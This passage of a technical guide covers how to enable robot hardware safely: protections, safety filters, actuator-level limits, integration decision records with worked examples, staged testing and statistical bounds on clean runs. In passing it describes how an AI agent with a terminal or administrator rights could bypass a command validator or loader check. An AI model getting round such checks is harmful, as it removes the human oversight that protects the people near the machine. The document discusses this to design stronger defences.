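The physical robot used a more complicated controller whose exact equation the researchers did not know. Its torques and positions differed from those in the simulation, and the difference grew with speed. The researchers replayed commands at 10 per second instead of the 30 used in training, which reduced the difference but did not explain it. The movement therefore ran at a third of the speed, with about a ninth of the kinetic energy.

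AIREC also had its own protections, including an emergency stop that triggered if the robot's balance point left a 12 by 12 cm square on the floor. Miller and colleagues put the same rule into the simulator, where breaking it ended the attempt and subtracted 1,000 from the reward, so the policy learned to stay within the limit. Modelling a protection during training is much better than loosening it afterwards.

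A second protection stopped the robot when a joint's commanded torque or position error exceeded its rated limit. In simulation, the software capped the torque and continued. This protection often stopped the physical robot while it was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, because the weight and the precision required brought several joints close to their limits. The researchers write that they "could not overcome this limitation directly", and they do not report how many stops occurred.

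Each stop may have correctly protected the motors, and with a mannequin it was only an interruption. The same stop would leave a patient suspended above a wheelchair, held by joints already near their limits, and if it cut the power, the arms might sink. A heavier person would make this more likely. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50 kg person would take 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. They appear to have put the person's whole weight on one shoulder, but if the two arms shared it equally, their other assumptions would still give about 250.

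Before such a robot lifts a person, it needs a safe state in which it keeps supporting them without power and a caregiver can lower them by hand. Raising the torque limit to avoid interruptions would remove a protection without providing that state. Miller and colleagues list stronger motors, whole-body touch sensing and force-limited control as remaining work, and they do not treat their demonstration as evidence that the robot is ready for patients.

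### The case for software filters

Software filters can still be useful where physical protections are stronger, because some hazards exist inside the space where the robot has to work. A robot that dismantles battery packs can cause a short circuit by touching two terminals with one metal tool, and a fence around the work cell would not prevent this. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) addresses the problem with an external filter that uses the geometry of the work cell and leaves the learned policy unchanged. An insulated tool would be a stronger protection than the filter wherever it can do the job.

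Filters can also adjust a command without stopping the work. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a method that solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. It finds the command closest to the policy's own while staying within the joint and collision limits. The team can add or change a limit without retraining the policy.

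Learned policies show little sign of refusing bad instructions. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of GR00T, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, with instructions that were impossible in the scene. The robot moved in all 400 episodes, and the two versions completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. The paper concludes that any guarantee against this has to come from outside the policy. The check it evaluated runs only once, at the start, and an unsuitable instruction from a planner will pass it.

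*ROSClaw* (2026) puts a validator between an AI agent and the robot. The validator permits only listed interfaces, limits the speed in direct motion commands, blocks changes to parameters and logs refused attempts. Repeated attempts at forbidden actions in this log give operators early warning. A separate stop command works regardless of the agent.

### The case against relying on filters alone

A filter calculates what is safe from a model of the machine, and the model can have the same errors as the simulator. Suppose a hand is 4 cm from the bench arm's tip. A filter that knows the brakes but not the delay permits √(2 × 5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.63 m/s. With a delay of 200 ms, the stopping distance at that speed is about 17 cm. The highest safe speed *v* satisfies

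0.2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5) = 0.04

which gives 0.18 m/s. The filter would be working exactly as designed while it allowed more than three times the safe speed.

Sometimes no safe command exists. If the tip is moving at 1 m/s towards a hand 5 cm away and needs at least 10 cm to stop, the optimisation problem has no solution. The guarantee in *Safe Execution of RL Policies* holds only while a solution exists. A filter therefore needs a specified response for when there is none, and it should intervene early enough to make that rare.

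A filter can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a filter that infers rules from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a lamp whose cord is looped around a glass pitcher. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher while the cord pulls it off the table.

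Learned filters extend protection to situations that are hard to write as equations, but there is little hardware evidence for them. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter on four simulated two-armed robots, and it reduced collisions on a fifth simulated robot that was not used in training. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrated a learned filter on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid that had to keep its balance and avoid boxes when somebody pushed it. The paper gives no formal guarantee, reports no harm statistics from the hardware and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. The robot's laser scanner updates ten times a second, so an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s moves 10 cm between scans.

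These results support using filters, since fewer dangerous commands mean fewer occasions when safety depends entirely on the brakes. They don't justify a weaker fence or a stronger motor. The team should choose the physical protections as if the filter passed every command.

### Enforcing limits at the actuator itself

A filter can stop only the commands that pass through it. *ROSClaw*'s validator checks the agent's tool calls, but an agent with a terminal, like the one in Chu and colleagues' experiments, might bypass it by writing a program that publishes motion commands directly. There are fewer ways around a check placed closer to the motor.

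*Proposal*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, suggests placing a small hardware device between the computer and the actuator. A machine-readable "safety contract" would state the limits on speed, acceleration and effort, the differences between development and field use, and what a stop means. Tests would send the device malformed messages and check that it does not lock up, and logs would let others audit the results. The developer says the aim is to make claims of enforcement testable, not to make robots safe.

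The draft lists three possible places for such limits: in the driver, in a wrapper around the controllers or outside ROS entirely. For protection against software faults, a device outside ROS is the best of the three, because it keeps working if the robot's computer crashes or an agent edits the configuration. But it also receives the least information. A device that receives only motor commands can enforce a speed limit, but it cannot detect whether the gripper holds a cup of water or whether opening it would drop a part on somebody's hand.

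A reply in the thread sets out what the tests should cover. They should look for a second route to the actuator, because most of the real failures its writer has seen came through one rather than through a weakness in the filter. They should kill the supervising process and record whether the actuator stops or keeps moving without supervision. They should also test under load, because a limit that holds at 10 commands a second may not hold at 200, and report the violation rate without any stress for comparison. The proposal is a draft with no published evidence that it prevents accidents, but a team can apply these tests to any filter it already has. On the bench arm, the first test may take only a minute. The team stops the filter, sends a small command from another program and checks whether the arm moves.

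## Writing the integration decision record

Enabling the bench arm's motors may require changing only one word in a launch file. The file's history will show who changed the word and when, but not why that person thought it was safe, which tests they relied on or how fast the arm may now move. An integration decision record is a short, dated document that supplies this information. It states why a team may enable a hardware backend, under what conditions and on whose authority.

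### Where the idea comes from

No published standard appears to define an "integration decision record". The closest match may be Eclipse S-CORE's *S-CORE integration scope in reference_integration repository* (2026), a decision record that an open-source vehicle software project filed under "Integration". However, it sets the scope of a software repository and does not address whether a machine may move. The practice draws on software design, chemical safety law and aerospace.

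Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record takes one or two pages and has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Nygard argued that a newcomer who finds an old decision without its reasons can only accept or reverse it blindly. Somebody who finds an unexplained speed limit of 0.25 m/s on the bench arm has the same choice. Nygard also advised keeping superseded records and marking them as such. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Nygard with the term but not with the older idea of a decision log, and recommends considering short records in other fields.

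These records explain decisions well, but they have no field for test evidence or for a named person who gives permission. US chemical safety law covers both. OSHA (1992) issued the rule for workplaces that handle highly hazardous chemicals, and eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the current text. Before changing a process, an employer must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. For new plant and significant modifications, a pre-startup safety review must then confirm, before the chemicals go in, that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, the operators have finished their training, and the employer has dealt with the findings of the hazard analysis or the change review.

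The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a stub with a hardware backend is not a replacement in kind, even though both accept the same commands. A specification for the arm would also cover its mass, reach and stopping distance, and a stub has none of these. The rule doesn't apply to a bench arm, but the same reasoning holds there.

Aerospace teams must produce specified evidence before they get permission to proceed. NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* separates the work a team must finish before a review from the criteria that reviewers then confirm. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, cites a Navy instruction that requires a flight readiness review before any new aircraft first flies. The instruction also requires a review before the first flight after a major change to the hardware, software, objectives or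 envelope (the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly), unless an earlier review covered that change.

The Ariane 501 inquiry board recommended something similar for all equipment that contains software. According to ESA's list of the board's recommendations, each piece of equipment would have a separate qualification review, where reviewers would see every restriction on its use. On Ariane 5, the restriction that mattered was hidden in a mass of documents.

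### What the record contains

| Field | What to write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Serial numbers, firmware, program and configuration | The team approves one machine and runs another |
| Tests | What was real and what was simulated in each | A thousand passes on a stub look like evidence about the arm |
| Hazard analysis | A link to the exact version | The analysis describes an older gripper |
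| Protections and proof | Each protection, and when somebody last saw it work on this machine | Everyone relies on a watchdog that nobody has tested |
| Permitted use | Highest speed and load, the place, and the people by name | Permission for a slow test turns into permission for daily work |
| Remaining risk | The harm that could still happen, and who accepts it | The person with authority never hears of it |
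| Rejected alternatives | Safer or simpler options, and why the team did not choose them | Somebody later tries one that the team had good reason to reject |
| Cancelling conditions | Events and a date that end the approval | The approval outlives the facts behind it |
| Return to the stub | The steps, in order | Somebody switches over while the arm is holding a part |

The versions must be a combination that the team has tested. With three versions each of the firmware, the program and the configuration file, there are 27 combinations, and the tests may cover only one. Eclipse S-CORE's *Infrastructure Design Decisions* describes the project's `known_good` manifest, which lists component revisions that have been validated as a set.

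A team will sometimes want to go ahead with a field incomplete. In NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, a waiver is a documented authorisation that releases a project from a requirement. The team can document the gap in the same way by writing, for example, "no test with a load yet; Berg accepts this until 15 December". This is much better than an empty cell, because a reader can tell that somebody considered the gap.

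### A complete record for the bench arm

The record below permits the arm to carry parts for the first time. An earlier record, decision 6, allowed it to move without carrying any. The names and numbers are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision 7, 1 December 2026 | Ana Ruiz may enable the hardware backend on bench arm 2 to move parts from tray to fixture. The stub cannot show whether the gripper holds them. |
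| Versions | Arm 0412, gripper G2, drive firmware 3.1.4, safety controller settings S9, program and configuration 8f2c1e |
| Tests | Stub: 400 jobs, copied feedback. Emulator: 60 lost connections, simulated arm. Real arm, decision 6: 200 jobs without parts. |
| Hazard analysis | HA-3, 24 November |
| Protections and proof | Safety controller limits tip speed and carrying height. Presence sensor stops the arm when a hand comes within 60 cm. Drive watchdog stops it after 100 ms. Spring holds the gripper closed without power. Ben Osei watched all four work on 30 November (log 31). Longest stop: 5.5 cm. |
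| Permitted use | 0.25 m/s; one 2 kg part, at most 5 cm above the bench; room 12; Ruiz and Li Chen only. Chen refills the tray with the motors disabled. |
| Remaining risk | Bruises from slow contact or a short drop; a trapped finger, with force up to the motor's current limit. Lab manager Tom Berg accepts this. Chen agrees. |
| Rejected alternatives | More emulator runs: no real grip. Running at 1 m/s: the sensor would have to detect a hand 1.1 m away. |
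| Cancelling conditions | Any change to the versions, load or room; a failed protection test; an unexplained movement; the end of 15 December |
| Return to the stub | Put the part in the fixture, disable the motors, lock off the power, then select the stub. |
| Approval | Osei (evidence), Berg (risk) |

The tests entry shows that nobody has yet tested the arm with a part in its gripper, which is what this decision permits. That is acceptable because the other entries keep the consequences small. The 60 cm in the protections entry is the 56 cm from the hazard analysis, rounded up.

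### A record that a reviewer should refuse

A weak record can have an entry in every field.

| Entry | Why the reviewer should refuse it |
|---|---|
| "Set `use_mock_hardware` to `false` so that we can proceed to hardware." | It describes the edit and gives no reason for it. |
| "Latest firmware, main branch." | Both may mean something different tomorrow. |
| "All 412 tests pass." | It does not say what responded to the commands. |
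| "Hazard analysis completed." | There is no link, so the reviewer cannot tell which gripper or room it covers. |
| "Emergency stop and watchdog present." | Nobody says that they work, or how far the arm travels before it stops. |
| "Low speed, trained staff only." | One person's low speed is 0.1 m/s and another's is 0.5 m/s. |
| "Residual risk: low." | It names no injury and nobody who accepts the risk. |
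| "Alternatives: none." | The team could at least have run the arm more slowly or for longer without a load. |
| "Valid until further notice." | Nothing will prompt anybody to look at it again. |
| "Roll back if there are problems." | Rolling back the software does not lower a part that the arm is holding up. |
| "Approved: A. Ruiz." | Ruiz wrote the record. |

The reviewer should refuse these entries, even though most of them could be true, because nobody could find out whether they were false. "Longest stop: 5.5 cm" is a better entry than "watchdog present" because anyone can check it with a ruler.

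The return procedure deserves particular attention because people usually need it after something has gone wrong. AcqNotes's list of questions for a test readiness review includes what the fall-back plan is and whether the testers have a safety release for any test that involves people.

### Who may approve

An approver has to judge whether the evidence is sound and whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Judging the evidence requires technical knowledge, and deciding whether to take the risk requires authority over the people and money involved, so the same person is often not the best judge of both.

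US defence policy has required more senior approval for larger risks. A presentation by NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, quotes rules under which a programme manager could accept low and medium risks. An executive at the next level had to accept a serious risk, and the head of acquisition for that branch had to accept a high one. A representative of the users also had to agree formally to any serious or high risk. The people closest to the project, who usually want it to go ahead, therefore could not accept its worst risks themselves.

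According to another NDIA presentation, the policy has required risk acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard since March 2007. An earlier concept required it only once, after engineers had finished reducing the risk. The first slow test of the bench arm already exposes somebody, so the team needs a record before that test as well as before regular work.

The risk table in the same presentation also rates any potentially catastrophic hazard as at least medium, however improbable, unless the engineers have eliminated it. This rule prevents analysts from making such a hazard look negligible by assigning it a tiny probability, which is what AECL did for the Therac-25.

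For the bench arm, the lab manager can reasonably accept a risk of bruises. If the remaining risk included a broken hand, the decision should go to somebody who could pay for a fence or cancel the project. Chen's agreement is necessary because Chen's hands are near the arm, but it is not enough, since an employee may find it hard to refuse.

The author should not be the only approver, even if nobody understands the arm better. An author who wrongly believes that the drive expects degrees will base the program, the test and the record on that belief. If authors overlook a dangerous mistake in 20% of records, and a second person who examines the evidence finds half of those mistakes, the share of records with an overlooked mistake falls to 10%. If the second person reads only the author's summary, the share may hardly fall, because the summary contains the same mistake. A reviewer should therefore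 open the test logs and watch at least one protection operate.

A developer working alone may have no colleague to ask. An engineer from another laboratory can watch a stop test over a video call, which is less thorough than a visit but still involves someone who does not share the developer's assumptions. If nobody can do this, the developer should use an arm too weak and slow to injure anyone.

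### Making the software check the record

A record in a folder does not prevent anybody from changing the flag. The program that loads the backend can enforce the decision by refusing to start without a valid record:

1. The loader checks that the approvers signed the record with digital keys that neither the author, the control program nor any AI agent can use.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, for the program and the configuration, and compares both with the record.
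3. It reads the serial number, the firmware version and the safety settings from the devices themselves.
4. It checks the expiry date and a list of cancelled records.
5. If everything matches, it loads the backend with the motors still disabled and writes the record's number in the log.

If any check fails, the loader should stop with an error. If it loaded the stub instead, the stub would report successful movements to an operator who believes the arm is running.

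If a decision expires during a job, the program should finish or safely abandon that job and then refuse the next one. For example, if decision 7 ends at midnight while the arm is carrying a part, cutting the power at midnight would create a hazard. The check for a valid decision must never delay a stop or disarm command, even when the record is missing or the computer that stores it has failed.

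This lock also slows legitimate work. An engineer fixing a faulty driver late in the evening may find both approvers asleep and will be tempted to add a bypass. It is better to agree beforehand on a narrow standing permission, for example to move one unloaded joint by a few degrees with nobody else in the room.

The loader cannot detect a heavier tool unless the tool identifies itself, and it cannot evaluate the quality of the hazard analysis. An agent with administrator rights might also bypass the loader's check, so the check is stronger if it runs on a separate computer that controls the drive's enable signal. The motors then have no power to move the arm until the check succeeds.

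### What CISA and its partners ask of operators

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives guidance on this kind of decision to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published the guidance on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary.

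Operators should first understand the risks that AI brings, train their staff, and consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they go ahead with AI, they should agree on roles and responsibilities with its manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. Testing should start on equipment built for tests, where a crude simulation is acceptable because it allows quick repetition. It should then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop. The AI should enter the production system only after "sufficient testing" there, and should then be tested further. CISA adds that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects do not need modelling, but those effects do need modelling for a robot arm next to a person.

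Several of the other requests fit directly into an integration decision record:

| What CISA asks for | Where it goes in the record |
|---|---|
| An inventory of AI components and of whatever relies on them | Versions |
| A human in the loop where AI actively controls equipment | Permitted use |
| Thresholds for going back to a system without AI | Cancelling conditions |
| A way to bypass or replace the AI when it fails | Return procedure |
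| Logs that distinguish the AI from human users and other machines | Protections and proof |

The record for an arm with a learned policy needs separate procedures for going back to a system without AI and for going back to the stub. If the policy on the bench arm starts to perform badly, a conventional controller can take over the real motors and put the part down, which a stub could not do.

CISA also writes that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. An agent may therefore draft the record and collect the version numbers, but it should not approve it or decide when the arm is safe to approach.

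The advice on human oversight is harder to apply. CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person who takes half a second to react cannot supervise each movement of an arm travelling at 1 m/s. On such a machine, human judgement is useful before the motors start and between jobs, but automatic protections have to handle anything that happens faster than a person can react.

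CISA's guidance places language models mostly in business systems, away from the controllers. That probably described most plants in 2025, but the agents that Chu and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote their own motion programs, although only in simulation. The guidance gives operators who connect such agents to equipment sound principles but few numbers. For example, it does not specify how much testing is enough, so the approvers have to decide that and write it down.

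### Does the paperwork prevent accidents?

Records can turn into forms that people fill in only because they have to. The best evidence for this objection comes from an explosion at a Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, described in the US Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016). Williams had both a change review and a pre-startup review.

The plant used two heat exchangers to boil propane with hot water. In early 2001 Williams installed valves so that one exchanger could run while workers cleaned the other. Closing the new valves cut an exchanger off from the relief valve that protected it from excess pressure. The plant was running again by late February, but Williams began its review of the change only on 2 March and approved it on 6 April. The reviewers answered a checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a", and decided that the valves needed no seals to hold them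 open and that the change needed no full hazard analysis.

The pre-startup review was a form with 21 questions. Management approved it even though nobody had answered whether a hazard analysis was complete or whether the relief valves were properly connected. The reviewers had also answered "yes" when asked whether all the necessary procedures were in place, although there was no specific procedure for switching between these exchangers.

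On 13 June 2013, a supervisor apparently opened the hot water valves on the idle exchanger. Nobody knew that liquid propane had collected in it. The propane expanded with no way out, and the exchanger exploded about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

The form had included some of the right questions twelve years earlier. Williams could start the plant without answering them, which is a good argument for a loader that rejects incomplete records. But a loader would not have helped with the wrong answers, and requiring an entry in every field may encourage people to invent one. After the accident, CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* called for an expert from outside the site to lead assessments of the plant's reviews.

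Surgery provides the best statistics on checklists. In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the first trial, in eight hospitals in eight countries, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0% (González Mariño, 2024, *Safety of surgery*).

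Hospitals across Ontario improved much less after adopting checklists than those in the first trial. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may still have helped, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly half, as in the first trial.

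González Mariño reviewed three meta-analyses, and all three associated the checklist with fewer deaths and complications. He rated confidence in their results as "critically low" because of flaws in the reviews, including how they combined results and assessed publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational, and hospitals that use checklists carefully may be better in other ways.

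The results may be mixed partly because teams often tick items without carrying them out. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared medical records with video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. On average, staff completed 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Even so, the records were poor evidence of what the team had done together.

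Completing the checklist may matter more than having it. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites a study by van Klei and colleagues in which the odds of death were 56% lower when staff completed the checklist, but no lower when they left it incomplete. Part of that difference may come from emergencies, in which patients are more likely to die and staff have less time to complete the checklist. In the hospital the paper examined, 93% of patients had the checklist in their chart, but only 22% of the checklists were complete.

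Mechanical ticking is probably less of a risk with integration decision records than with surgical checklists, because a surgical team repeats the same list several times a day, while a robotics team may write a new record only every few weeks. However, large studies support the surgical checklist, and there seems to be no comparable study of integration decision records. The case for these records therefore rests mostly on accidents such as Ariane 501 and Geismar, where people made decisions without examining a specific assumption.

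The surgical results suggest how to write the record. An entry that requires a measurement is harder to fill in without thinking than a checkbox, and a log made by the test equipment is more reliable than memory of the test. Occasionally, an outsider should take the record to the machine, trigger one of the protections and measure how far the arm moves before it stops.

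## Enabling the hardware in stages

An integration decision record permits only one use of a machine, so a team also has to decide how many stages to put between the stub and daily work. Ideally, each stage adds only one thing that could cause harm or reveal a fault, such as motor power, speed or a person within reach. If something goes wrong, the team then has few possible causes to check. Eight stages are enough for the bench arm.

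| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Sign to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation with measured delay and injected faults | The arm settles, and every fault leads to the planned safe state | Growing oscillation; a fault that the program misses |
| 2. Real sensors, outputs disconnected | Logged commands point towards the target wherever somebody moves the arm | A command in the wrong direction; a frozen reading |
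| 3. Hardware-in-the-loop: real drive and safety controller, simulated arm | The drive begins to stop within 100 ms of the last command | A late stop, or one that needs a second attempt |
| 4. Driver connected to the arm, motor power off | The first command matches the measured position | The reported position changes while the arm is still |
| 5. One unloaded axis, a few degrees | The right joint moves the right way by the right amount | Another joint moves, or the movement continues too long |
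| 6. All axes at up to 0.25 m/s, nobody in reach | Stops within 5.6 cm; 300 varied jobs without a dangerous event | A longer stop; an unexplained movement |
| 7. Full speed, nobody in reach | Stops within 30 cm; motor temperature levels off | A stop longer than the slower tests predicted |
| 8. People nearby, at the speed the hazard analysis allows | Presence sensor and contact forces pass tests that involve no person | People reach in or lean over in ways the analysis left out |

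When one of these signs appears, the team should return to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. For example, if the arm overshoots at stage 6 because the delay is longer than anyone had measured, the team should return to stage 1 and put the new figure in the simulation. The motors have power from stage 5 onwards, so each of those stages needs its own permission in a decision record.

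### Before the motors have power

Once the stage 1 simulation includes the bench arm's 200 ms delay, it takes a few minutes to find that a gain of 10 per second, which worked on the stub, makes the simulated arm swing wider and wider. With a gain of 3 per second, the arm settles after a slight overshoot.

In stage 2 the program reads the arm's real sensors, but its commands go only to a log. One person moves the unpowered arm by hand while another checks which way each command would have moved it. In stage 3 testers can repeatedly unplug cables, kill the control program and cut the power, because there is no physical arm that could fall. This test should include every component that has its own software, since Boeing missed Starliner's thruster fault by leaving one out.

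Two published checklists cover the next steps. *Sim-to-Real Handoff* lists six checks for a small arm:

1. With the power off, move each joint to its limits and compare the readings with the configuration.
2. Place the arm in its home position by hand, run the reset command without torque and compare the angles.
3. Turn on the torque and send the arm home at no more than 10% of its maximum speed, with somebody near the stop button.
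4. Send a command that the limits should clamp.
5. Check that "open" and "closed" are the right way round for the gripper.
6. Run the homing routine in open air and look for any remaining error.

The tutorial allows faster movements or learned policies only after that. One weakness of this order is that the clamp test comes after the first powered movement. The team can do the test earlier, with the torque off, by reading the command that the driver would have sent. The team also needs to convert the 10% rule into a speed. For the bench arm, it means 0.1 m/s and a stopping distance of about 2 cm, but an arm whose tip can reach 3 m/s would start at 0.3 m/s.

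The tutorial also supplies five automated tests to run before powering the arm. One checks that a movement command changes the observed position. When the sensors have power but the motors do not, this test should fail, because the arm has not moved. A pass suggests that the driver is reporting the commanded position instead of the measured one. The test should pass once the motors have power, so it is worth running again then.

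UniROS's *Creating a real-hardware environment* is a guide for people who train policies in simulation and then run them on a robot. A simulated reset returns the robot to its starting position instantly, but a reset on hardware is another movement, and the guide warns against choosing random starting positions without checking for collisions. It also includes questions about whether the reward could favour smashing into the table, whether attempts end reliably after a collision, and whether the stop button is within reach.

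The guide's sample program is less cautious than its checklist. The program sends five random actions, and the guide recommends starting with "a tiny number of steps" and a hand near the stop button. But if each action is a joint position, five steps can move the arm a long way. Two random positions within the bench arm's shoulder range of 4 radians are, on average, a third of the range apart, and moving between them shifts the tip about 1.3 m. Limiting the size of the first movement is therefore safer than limiting the number of movements. The sample program also resets the robot automatically when an attempt ends, so after a collision the arm would move again before anyone had looked at it.

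The guide's other way to stop is to press Ctrl+C, which ends the script. The manufacturer's driver runs as a separate program and may finish a movement it has already accepted, so the team should test Ctrl+C during a slow movement before relying on it.

### Is 250 mm/s slow enough?

The bench arm's first movements with all its joints are at 0.25 m/s. With a 200 ms delay, the tip travels 5 cm before the brakes act and 0.6 cm during braking, a total of 5.6 cm. The current robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, permits this speed. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the standard requires every robot application to have a reduced-speed function with a limit no greater than 250 mm/s. By default, the function must meet performance level *d*, though a designer can justify another level with a fuller risk assessment. The European Union listed the standard in its Official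 Journal on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its robot meets the Machinery Directive requirements it covers.

The arm's 0.25 m/s is the highest speed allowed, so it leaves no room for error. If the speed controller overshoots by 10%, the tip moves at 0.275 m/s. It would be better to command 0.2 m/s and let the safety controller enforce 0.25 m/s. Christian Leng of the automation company KEBA said in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that the draft standard requires safe monitoring of the speed of Class II robots in this mode. Class II covers most robots. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, puts the limits for the weaker Class I at 10 kg, 50 newtons and 0.25 m/s. The bench arm can reach 1 m/s, so it belongs in Class II unless its gearing makes that speed impossible.

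Nobody stands within the arm's reach at stage 6, despite the low speed. The stopping distance depends on the delay as well as the speed. If somebody has to notice a problem and press a button, half a second of reaction time adds 12.5 cm, for a total of about 18 cm. A slow arm can also trap a hand. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* warns that even harmless-looking robots with a payload of 3 kg can have very dangerous uses.

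ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a manual high-speed mode alongside the reduced-speed one, and recommends a selector that people can lock in each position. The team has little reason to use the high-speed mode on the bench arm, because they can run the fast tests from outside the arm's reach.

Going from 0.25 to 1 m/s in one step would waste the information from the slow tests. Dividing the stopping distance *d* by the speed *v* gives

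*d*/*v* = τ + *v*/(2*a*)

which is a straight line. A stop of 5.6 cm at 0.25 m/s gives 0.225 seconds, and one of 12.5 cm at 0.5 m/s gives 0.25 seconds. Extending the line to 1 m/s gives 0.3 seconds, or 30 cm. The team can check the prediction at 0.75 m/s, where the arm should stop in about 21 cm. If it takes 25 cm, the brakes may be slipping or the drive may have reached its current limit, and full speed would be worse. Small errors grow in this calculation, though. Misreading the slowest stop by half a centimetre shifts the prediction for full speed by 4 cm, so it pays to measure each stop several times.

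### How much a clean run proves

If a machine fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The 95% upper bound is therefore about

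*p* = 3/*n*

This is the counterpart, for separate runs, of the bound for hours of testing that showed how weak the Therac-25's evidence was.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first rows use the exact formula because 3/*n* is too high for short tests. One successful demonstration is compatible with a machine that fails 19 times in 20. At a minute per run, 300 runs take five hours and 3,000 take fifty, so a small team can reasonably show a failure rate below 1% but not one below 0.01%. For rarer failures, the team has to rely on the protections, which testers can trigger on purpose. If they cut the connection 60 times and the machine stops safely every time, they have shown that the watchdog fails less than about 5% of the time.

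The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but in robot tests they often are not. Suppose the team runs 300 jobs as 30 repeats of 10 tray positions, and whether the arm fails depends entirely on the position. The test then contains only 10 independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Moving the tray, changing the light and starting from different poses provide more evidence than repeating the same job overnight.

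One failure in 300 runs raises the bound only to about 1.6%, which may look tolerable. But the team will presumably fix the fault, and the earlier runs then belong to a different program, so the count has to restart at zero. That tempts people to blame a failure on the test. Writing down, before the first run, what counts as a failure removes much of that temptation.

### Statistical verification of learned policies

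A simulator can produce thousands of runs in the time a physical arm needs for ten, and researchers have used this speed to give a learned policy a statistical guarantee. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build on a method from *SMC-ES* (2026). They define a region of starting states and a random pattern of disturbances, train a policy on a few examples and test it on new ones drawn at random. Any example in which the policy breaks a safety limit or misses its promised performance goal is added to the training set. Training resumes, and verification restarts from scratch. If a full round of testing finds no such example, they enlarge the region and repeat.

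They set both the permitted failure rate and the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion at 1%. A test of fixed length would need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which means 459 clean runs. The logic is the same as for the 300 runs of the bench arm, with 99% confidence in place of 95%.

Curcio and colleagues tried this on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. For the cart, the verified region was 6.14 times as large as the one a conventional mathematical proof covered, and for the quadrotor it was 224 times as large. If these figures compare volumes, as they appear to, both correspond to about 57% more room in each direction, because the cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12.

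Policies from four ordinary reinforcement learning methods did much worse, although their training rewards didn't show it. They earned similar total rewards by the end of training, but even in the smaller region they broke the safety limits in 2.6 to 13.7% of runs with the cart and 5.3 to 47.6% with the quadrotor. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it used up to 1,000 processor cores for many hours and the ordinary methods used one core.

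Quadrotor policies that passed in the first simulator did not always pass in the next. Those from the first round of training, verified only for the original region, could not complete a course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. Policies from the final round completed the course and then flew the real quadrotor successfully, even in the wind of a large fan. The second simulator was therefore a useful check before enabling the hardware. Curcio and colleagues also suggest that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for hardware.

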